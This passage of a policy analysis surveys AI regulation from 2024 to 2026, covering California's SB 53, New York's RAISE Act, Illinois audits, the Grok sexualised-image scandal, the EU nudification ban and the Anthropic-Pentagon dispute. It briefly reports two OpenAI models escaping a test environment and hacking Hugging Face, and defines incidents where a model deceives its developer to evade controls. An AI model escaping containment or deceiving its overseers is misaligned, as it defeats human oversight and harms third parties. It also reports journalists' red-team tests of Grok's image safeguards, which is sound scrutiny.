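- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days;
- send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

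Smaller developers whose models cross the compute threshold only have to publish basic information at release and report incidents. Any developer has to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Under SB 53, California's emergency officials should receive regular summaries of the risks from models that companies are using internally, before any customer has used them. China's Measures exempt internal use, and the CAC requires a filing only when a company offers a service to the public. But SB 53 does not let the Californian officials stop the internal use or a later release, even if a summary alarms them.

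SB 53 dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement, the annual audit and the ability to seek a court order against a release. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's global affairs chief, asked Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* to treat compliance with federal and international frameworks as compliance with state law. SB 53 allows something similar only for incident reports, and only when the federal rules are at least as strict as the state's.

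*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments also narrowed the protection for whistleblowers. SB 53's new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with a different job who was the first to notice that a model had deceived its developer would have to rely on older, more general laws.

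*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and allows only the Attorney General to sue. Assuming the same 30% chance of punishment used earlier for the EU's fines, this penalty deters a company only from violations that would gain it less than $300,000. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for a violation is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

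A developer can also incur this penalty by breaking its own framework, so its voluntary promises become legally binding. But SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, so vague promises carry less legal risk than precise ones. A developer whose model exceeds a limit in its framework can change the limit if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### New York passes a ban and then repeals it

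In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which went further than what California's legislature passed. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) says that a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defines critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or a model's largely autonomous criminal conduct.

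The act defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. Developers had to put safeguards in place before deployment and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The Attorney General could seek an injunction and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after the legislature agreed to change it. She objected in her memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

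The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced nearly all of the RAISE Act's text with rules modelled on SB 53. It removed the ban and the injunctions, and took internal use out of the definition of "deploy". It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with 15 days in California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

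Under the amendments, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of supervision costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people. It contains no test results, and the state does not judge whether the model is safe. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

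New York's reporting requirements may expand, because a new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can write further reporting rules. For example, it could require companies to provide details after an incident. But the office cannot order a company to hold back a model.

### Illinois adds an outside auditor

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require an annual independent audit of AI developers' compliance. The Illinois Senate Democrats quoted an adviser who said the act "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure".

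The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats most of the duties in SB 53, with New York's 72-hour deadline and fines. From 2027, developers must file a disclosure statement like New York's. The framework and audits become compulsory in 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

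The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the developer's own framework, and examines its internal controls. If the framework permits a dangerous release, the developer can pass the audit and release the model. The developer publishes the report with redactions, and the act also lets it redact the version it gives officials. SB 1047 would have given California's Attorney General the full report.

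An auditor could still discover that a developer never ran a test it had promised, which a regulator reading the company's own summary might miss. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois account for about 40% of the American AI market. Large developers will probably adopt one set of procedures for all three states, unless federal law overrides the state laws.

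The four questions from the opening section show how far the laws differ.

| Law | What triggers it? | Who decides on release? | Who must prove what? | What if the company refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Launch of a public service that could influence opinion | The CAC | The company must show that its model passes | It cannot launch lawfully, and officials can suspend or block the service |
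| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training, release and most internal use | The developer, unless a court intervenes | The state must prove an unreasonable risk | Injunction, or a fine of up to 10% of the training compute cost, then 30% |
| SB 53 | Mainly release, internal use and incidents | The developer | The state must prove a missing report, false statement or broken promise | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
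| RAISE Act as passed | Release, most internal use and incidents | The developer, unless a court intervenes | The state must prove a breach, such as an unreasonable risk | Injunction, or a fine of up to $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | As in SB 53, plus a company filing | The developer | As in SB 53 | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not filing |
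| Illinois | As in New York, plus a yearly audit | The developer | As in SB 53, with an auditor's report as possible evidence | As in New York |

### The first year of disclosure

Supporters of disclosure argue that companies behave better when outsiders can compare their conduct with their promises. Before SB 53, a company could break such a promise without any specific legal penalty. In August 2025, xAI published a safety policy. According to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, the company soon released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that violated the policy. An industry watchdog found the violation in the company's own documents.

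The first known allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the coding model as highly capable at cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and called the framework's wording ambiguous. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance".

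Disclosure worked here to the extent that outsiders could find a possible violation and OpenAI had to answer them in public. But the model was already on sale, and the dispute was about what OpenAI had meant by a sentence it had written. At the end of September, Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, reported that California's Attorney General was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. No fine under SB 53 was publicly known by then, so the penalty clause had not been tested in court.

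A more serious gap appeared in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident triggered no disclosure rule. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident must involve either death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

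New York's original act might have covered the escape. Its list of safety incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and the critical failure of technical controls, provided the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The March amendments replaced this list with California's definition four months before the escape.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener now considers the narrowing of California's law a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training, a change that would also bind its competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, called the request a break with the assumption that companies always want fewer rules. Ziosi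 (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California applies SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

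## Grok's sexualised images and the ban that followed, 2026

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, while an AI product was causing a kind of harm that the law does not address. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) reports that in late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X added picture editing by Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI. A user could reply to a stranger's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly.

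The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of these showed people who appeared to be women. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample and counted sexualised images of children, a broader category than the legal definition of abuse material.

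### Blocks and investigations in January

Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to respond (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). On 9 January, xAI limited image generation to paying users, who could still make sexualised images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

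By then X had gone further, saying that the Grok account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X also promised to stop the "undressing" of real people in countries where this is illegal. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change on 15 January but kept its investigation open.

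| Authority | Legal basis | What it could order | First formal steps | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia's communications ministry | 2020 rules on online services | A block by internet providers | Block on 10 January | X promised safeguards, and the ministry conditionally lifted the block on 1 February |
| Malaysia's communications regulator | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | A block by internet providers | Notices on 3 and 8 January, block on 11 January | X added safeguards, and the regulator lifted the block on 23 January |
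| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | Changes to the service, fines and, through a court, a block | Investigation on 12 January | X announced wider restrictions within three days |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Information, interim measures, changes to the service and fines | Investigation on 26 January | The case was still open in early December |

The Asian authorities acted fastest and had the simplest power, which was to cut off access to Grok without first proving a breach in a long procedure. X had to satisfy them before they restored access. The Philippines did so too later in January, after xAI promised changes.

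Ofcom has to follow a slower procedure. It is examining whether X protected people in Britain from illegal content and updated its risk assessment before significantly changing its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Ofcom expected its next step, a provisional decision, to take a few months, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

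Several other authorities opened cases under their own laws. California's Attorney General demanded on 16 January that xAI stop producing the images. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, and the British and Irish data protection authorities began investigations that month. One feature had exposed the companies to platform, consumer, criminal and privacy law at once, and no single authority was in charge.

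### Why the EU turned to its platform law

The Commission could not have used the AI Act against Grok's images in January. Its power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, as did the duty to label deepfakes. A label would not have helped much, because a sexualised image of a real woman humiliates her even when it is marked as artificial. Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices, did not mention sexual images. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, told Kroet that "there was perceived to be a lacuna in the law".

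The Digital Services Act (DSA) already applied because Grok was built into X. The DSA's strictest rules cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Under Articles 34 and 35, these services must assess the serious risks they create, including illegal content and harm to women and children, and take measures to reduce them. They must do this every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

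The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation into whether X had properly considered what users would do with Grok's functions before adding them to its service in the EU. The Commission can win its case by showing that X had not, without having to show that each sexualised image was illegal.

Vergnolle's study suggests that the evidence for this is strong. X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them, and in one it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess, though X might argue that Grok is a separate product.

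The DSA gives the Commission a series of tools, most of which Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, sets out:

- It can demand information and order a company to preserve evidence. On 8 January it told X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026.
- It can order interim measures if the matter is urgent, users risk serious damage and there appears to be an infringement. It could use them to have a feature switched off while the investigation continues.
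- It can accept commitments, which are binding promises that end the case without a fine.
- If it finds a breach, it can order changes and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, with further penalties for each day that the company disobeys.
- As a last resort, it can seek a temporary block, but the threshold is very high and a court has to be involved.

Guido Noto La Diega, a law professor, points out in the University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes* that these powers allow the Commission to order X to change Grok's image feature or switch it off. In January the Commission warned that it might use interim measures if X did not make meaningful changes. The case was still open on 3 December, more than ten months after it began. Vergnolle that day called it a test of whether the Commission could secure "meaningful consequences" even where the illegality was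 least in doubt.

The DSA case concerns X and does not directly cover Grok's separate website and app, which the Commission had not designated as a very large service. A chatbot can come under the DSA's strictest rules in its own right if enough people use it to search. Peers notes that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, so the Commission can now use all of these tools against OpenAI too.

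### Whether the restrictions worked

Nine Reuters journalists in Britain and the United States tested Grok after X announced its restrictions. They uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often telling the chatbot that the person had not consented. From 14 to 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). On 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43 (67%). The 14-percentage-point fall has a standard error of about nine points, so it could be due to chance. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests.

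The journalists' tests show that anyone could still get such images without technical skill. The percentages do not measure how often Grok complied with ordinary users, because the journalists chose their own prompts. Grok's public account on X had stopped producing the images in large numbers, but the chatbot still made them in private conversations. The restrictions therefore reduced the public humiliation of victims much more than they reduced Grok's ability to make the images.

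### Regulators or bad publicity

X and xAI changed Grok twice in about a week, faster than OpenAI met Italy's conditions for ChatGPT in 2023. Supporters of regulation can point out that the first change came on the day of Ofcom's deadline and the second within three days of Ofcom opening a formal investigation. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access only after X had promised or added safeguards. X also applied part of its second change only in countries where the images were illegal, which would make little sense if it had been worried only about its reputation.

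On the other hand, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had ordered X to change anything by 15 January. Journalists, researchers and politicians had been condemning the images for two weeks, and X applied some of its restrictions worldwide, including in countries where no regulator had acted. It fixed the public account better than the private chatbot, as one would expect from a company responding to publicity. Outsiders cannot check what X told Ofcom, because Ofcom cited a legal exemption when someone asked for X's response.

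But bad publicity does not always deter companies. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde article that Vergnolle cites. X has called the French investigation politically motivated. If the prosecutors are right, publicity alone could have made the problem worse.

The most likely explanation is that publicity made regulators act quickly, and the threat of blocks and fines made the publicity damaging to X. The Asian blocks are the best evidence that regulators can get a quick change, because the authorities would restore access only if X made changes. The British and European investigations are weaker evidence, because X acted before either had concluded. X might also have responded very differently to regulators if the product had been less notorious.

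### What the nudification ban forbids

When the scandal broke, EU lawmakers were already negotiating the AI Omnibus, which they used to add two prohibitions to Article 5. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text. The first covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is no defence.

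Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the particular picture. Yokota (2026), in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?*, explains that someone who posts a holiday photo has not agreed to a nude version of it. Labelling the image as fictional does not remove the need for consent.

The ban applies to providers and deployers. A provider may not place a system on the EU market if it is intended to make such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards are inadequate. A deployer may not use any system to make it. But the AI Act does not treat someone acting privately as a deployer, so a teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photo does not break the Act, though they may commit a crime under national law.

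The ban would not cover many of the pictures that caused the scandal. Under the EU's recitals, intimate parts include genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and the ban excludes partly nude pictures that reveal none of these and show no sexual activity. It would usually cover a request to put a woman in transparent underwear, but not one to put her in an ordinary bikini. The rule on children relies on an older EU definition of abuse material, so it may also miss pictures that are only suggestive. The DSA is broader because it requires X to reduce risks to women and children even where a picture is lawful.

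### The safeguards a general image generator needs

Suppose a company wants to launch a picture editor for holiday photos and advertisements, and testers find that it will undress people if they describe the picture indirectly. The company didn't design the editor to do this, but the result is foreseeable and reproducible, so the company may not launch it in the EU without adequate safeguards. The ban therefore sets a condition that general products, as well as tools sold as "nudifiers", must meet before release. As with the CV-screening tool, however, the company itself judges whether it has met the condition.

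The recitals suggest safeguards for each stage, from training to use. The company can remove sexual images from the training data and train the model to refuse certain requests. It can also filter what users type and what the model produces, watch for accounts that repeatedly try to make prohibited images, and let victims report misuse. When people find a way round the safeguards, the company has to respond. If it sells a tool meant for sexual images, it also needs a reliable way to obtain and prove the consent of the person shown.

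The law sets no maximum failure rate for the safeguards. Article 5 requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, but the recitals also accept measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood and match the state of the art. A company whose product gave testers a nude picture of a real person in three of 1,000 attempts could not be sure that it was allowed to launch. A company whose product failed far more often than its competitors' would have a weak case, and Grok would probably not have passed on the results Reuters got in January. The Commission published draft guidelines only on the day the ban began and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

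Regulators can also test a product with less legal risk than before. Making child abuse images is a crime almost everywhere, which has deterred researchers from checking whether a model will produce them. According to the recitals, the ban does not stop legitimate testing of a system's compliance where national law provides a defence.

### Reaching small and anonymous sites

The AI Office, which supervises systems built into very large platforms, would enforce the ban against Grok. It can inspect premises in the EU, demand access to the system and order its withdrawal. But it would need the company's agreement to reuse the Commission's DSA file on X, because the recitals require consent before officials use information gathered under one law to enforce the other.

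Most dedicated nudification tools come from much smaller operators, whom national authorities supervise. On the afternoon of 2 December, nine of the ten leading sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation counted over 38 million visits to these sites in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The only site that appeared to have closed was governed by Estonian law, which made it easy for an EU authority to act against its operator. The operators of the other nine had had more than four months' notice, though one day is too short to judge a ban.

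Fines do little to deter such operators. For a small company the limit is 7% of turnover, so a site with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000. An authority also has to identify the operator before fining it, and an operator outside the EU can ignore a fine, as Clearview AI did.

Authorities can instead act through the companies that these sites depend on. The EU's general regulation on product inspections lets them require that access to a website be restricted when there is no other effective way to remove a serious risk. Users can get round a block with a VPN, and an operator can move to a new address, but many casual users will not follow. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* found in 2025 that five of ten leading sites used services from the internet company Cloudflare and six let users log in with a Google account. Meta ran more than 25,000 advertisements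 for such tools that year.

On the day the ban began, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping these tools off their platforms. All three run services covered by the DSA's strictest rules, so the Commission can pursue them even if it never finds the people behind a site. The ban does not bind a company that only hosts a site, advertises it or processes its payments. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) argues that these companies should have their own duties, and that search engines should drop a site entirely once authorities have seized it. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography.

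Pressure can work on a small operator that the authority can identify. In 2025, Australia's online safety regulator took action against a British company behind three of the most widely used nudification services, and the company withdrew them from Australia, though people elsewhere could still use them. Removing an app also leaves its underlying model available. The Next Web reports that AI Forensics found that only 3% of the image tools it examined on Hugging Face moderated their own output. The new prohibitions apply to AI systems, so they do not directly forbid publishing model weights that others can use to build another app.

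## What governments could not obtain, change or take back, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI met Italy's conditions for ChatGPT because it wanted its Italian users back. A regulator has much less influence over a company that would rather stay out of the market, or that will accept losing a customer to keep its terms. It also has little control over a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Features that Apple and Meta kept out of the EU

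In June 2024 Apple announced that EU users would not get Apple Intelligence, its new AI features for writing, pictures and the assistant Siri, that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to let rival products work with their own. Apple said this requirement could force it to weaken users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the announcement as an admission that the features would harm competition.

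Some evidence supports Apple's explanation. The Commission had applied the DMA to the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad but not the Mac, and Mac owners in the EU could use Apple Intelligence from October 2024. But Apple brought it to European iPhones in spring 2025 even though the DMA had not changed, so the law had not made a launch impossible. Apple likewise held back live translation through AirPods from the EU in September 2025, then released it there in December.

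Meta objected to data protection rules. In June 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked it to delay training its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta postponed launching its AI assistant in Europe. A month later it said it would also withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta still planned to release them in Britain, where data protection law is nearly identical, so it seems to have worried less about the text of the law than about how EU authorities would apply it.

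Meta's assistant reached the EU in March 2025, at first without its image features. The licences for the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2 and Llama 4, whose weights Meta published, gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. They could only use products others had built with these models.

No EU authority could have ordered either company to launch. The Commission can require Apple to make an existing iPhone feature work with other companies' headphones, but it cannot require Apple to offer the feature. Competition law sometimes forces a dominant company to supply something its rivals cannot do without, but only under narrow conditions. That remedy is meant for competitors, not for consumers who want the newest software.

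This gives companies some bargaining power, because users who miss out may blame the regulator. But a company that stays away loses sales in a market of about 450 million people, which helps explain why both companies came back within a year or so. A delay does not always harm the public, since the law is meant to keep features off the market when a company cannot offer them lawfully.

### Europe asks for Claude Mythos

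The EU was less willing to wait for a model that could find weaknesses in its computer networks than for a better Siri. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. The model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic chose not to release it to the public. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, counts roughly 200 organisations with access to the preview version, including the US government.

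Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported on 28 May that Commission officials were travelling to San Francisco to learn more about what Mythos could do and to ask Anthropic to make it available to the EU. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also wanted access because defenders who had it early could repair their software before attackers got a similar tool. It spent weeks petitioning Anthropic for a place in Glasswing, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS.

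ENISA got its place shortly before the US government intervened. In June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. Three days later it had to take the new models offline because the US Commerce Department, citing national security, had ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. ENISA lost its access, while some of the earliest testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview. Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) reported that by 27 June Anthropic had permission to restore the full model, but only to some American users.

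ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that selected partners had received it three months earlier. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that negotiations took five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The EU had a detailed law, but Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no legal power to demand a model, had tested the Mythos preview months earlier because Britain had a good relationship with the developer. CEPS cites the institute's finding that the preview completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time.

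Part of the reason is that the Commission could not demand access to a model for an evaluation until 2 August, when its power to do so under Article 92 of the AI Act took effect. ENISA's access became public about six weeks later. The new power may have made Anthropic more willing to agree, but the talks had started long before, and nobody has reported that the Commission used it.

If the same dispute arose today, Article 92 would help with the first of the EU's two requests. The AI Office could demand access to Mythos to test how well it attacks computer networks, probably with help from ENISA's experts, and could fine Anthropic for refusing. But Article 92 covers only evaluations, so it would not entitle ENISA to use Mythos to search European hospitals' software for weaknesses, or oblige Anthropic to sell the model to European banks.

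Even a demand to test a model could fail. A developer that had not supplied the model to anyone in the EU could argue that the Act did not yet apply to it. If the US government had forbidden the developer to give foreigners access, the developer would have to break either American or European law. Because fines require intent or negligence, a company obeying its own government's order would have a plausible defence. CEPS complains that the EU has been "queuing" for access to models that threaten its own infrastructure. Article 92 strengthens the AI Office's claim to access, but the US government can still block it.

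### The Pentagon demands "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Their dispute was about how the Pentagon could use models it already had.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon developed. Anthropic's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might identify a target, decide that it met the criteria for an attack and launch a weapon by itself.

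In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on its use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that lawmakers had not written the existing surveillance laws with AI in mind. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

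On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Only the second threat would have given the Pentagon what it wanted. It also implied that Claude was essential to national security, while the first implied that Claude endangered it.

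Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude.

### Two courts reach opposite results

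The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each in a different court. A federal court in California suspended one designation in March, but in April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. It weighed the financial harm to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that, as a result, Anthropic could not work for the Pentagon but could work for other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

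The final rulings also went different ways.

| | California court, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can be a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
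| Do openly stated restrictions count? | No | Yes |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld by two judges to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had changed its reasons. The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change it during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot alter, shut down or even observe a model once it runs on the Pentagon's systems. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version, but Lin found no evidence of such a plan. She noted that a day after the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator had written that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also noted that other parts of the government were discussing with Anthropic how to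 use Mythos.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) took a broader view of the danger. Anthropic trains each version of Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users before. The majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not change a model already installed, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found this insufficient. It reasoned that the Pentagon could not rely on models "trapped in amber" and would always need the next version, which Anthropic would also have trained.

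Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers deceptive acts, not restrictions that a supplier states openly. She warned that any supplier that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's terms or be labelled a threat.

The wording "any person" supports the majority's reading, but that reading is hard to limit. Every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so any of them could now count as a supply chain risk. CCIA, a technology industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling adds to the uncertainty for all contractors.

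On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

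### Refusing to buy and punishing speech

Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government from punishing people or companies for what they say. The Pentagon had bought Claude for two years with the restrictions in place and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance. It called the company a security risk only after the dispute became public.

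Lin agreed. The Pentagon wrote in its memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology" in his announcement. Under the test Lin applied, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech, which it could not do.

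The appeals court replied that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a large contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and it acted only when he rejected the contract term.

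This timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's general views were not the cause. It is weaker evidence about the final week, because Amodei refused the term and criticised it in the same public statement. The two courts also judged different measures. The appeals court reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, which a failed negotiation explains fairly well. Lin also reviewed the ban on private companies' dealings with Anthropic and the order to every federal agency, and a failed contract with the military does not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude.

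The scope of the measures matters because American courts distinguish between the government as a buyer and the government as a sovereign that regulates everyone. A buyer can choose another product, insist on its own terms and end a contract. Courts also give it more freedom to react to what its contractors say, weighing its practical interests against their speech. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude, and her ruling lets it end its contracts lawfully. But she held that the government exceeded a buyer's powers when it tried to stop private companies from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military. She found no law authorising that ban, which the government needed.

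Supporters of the Pentagon reply that a military customer needs more certainty than this allows. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses. The Pentagon's negotiator claimed that Anthropic had proposed that officials call it in real time to ask for an exception. No commander would want to do that during an attack. The need for certainty is a strong reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to bar a defence contractor from using Claude for payroll.

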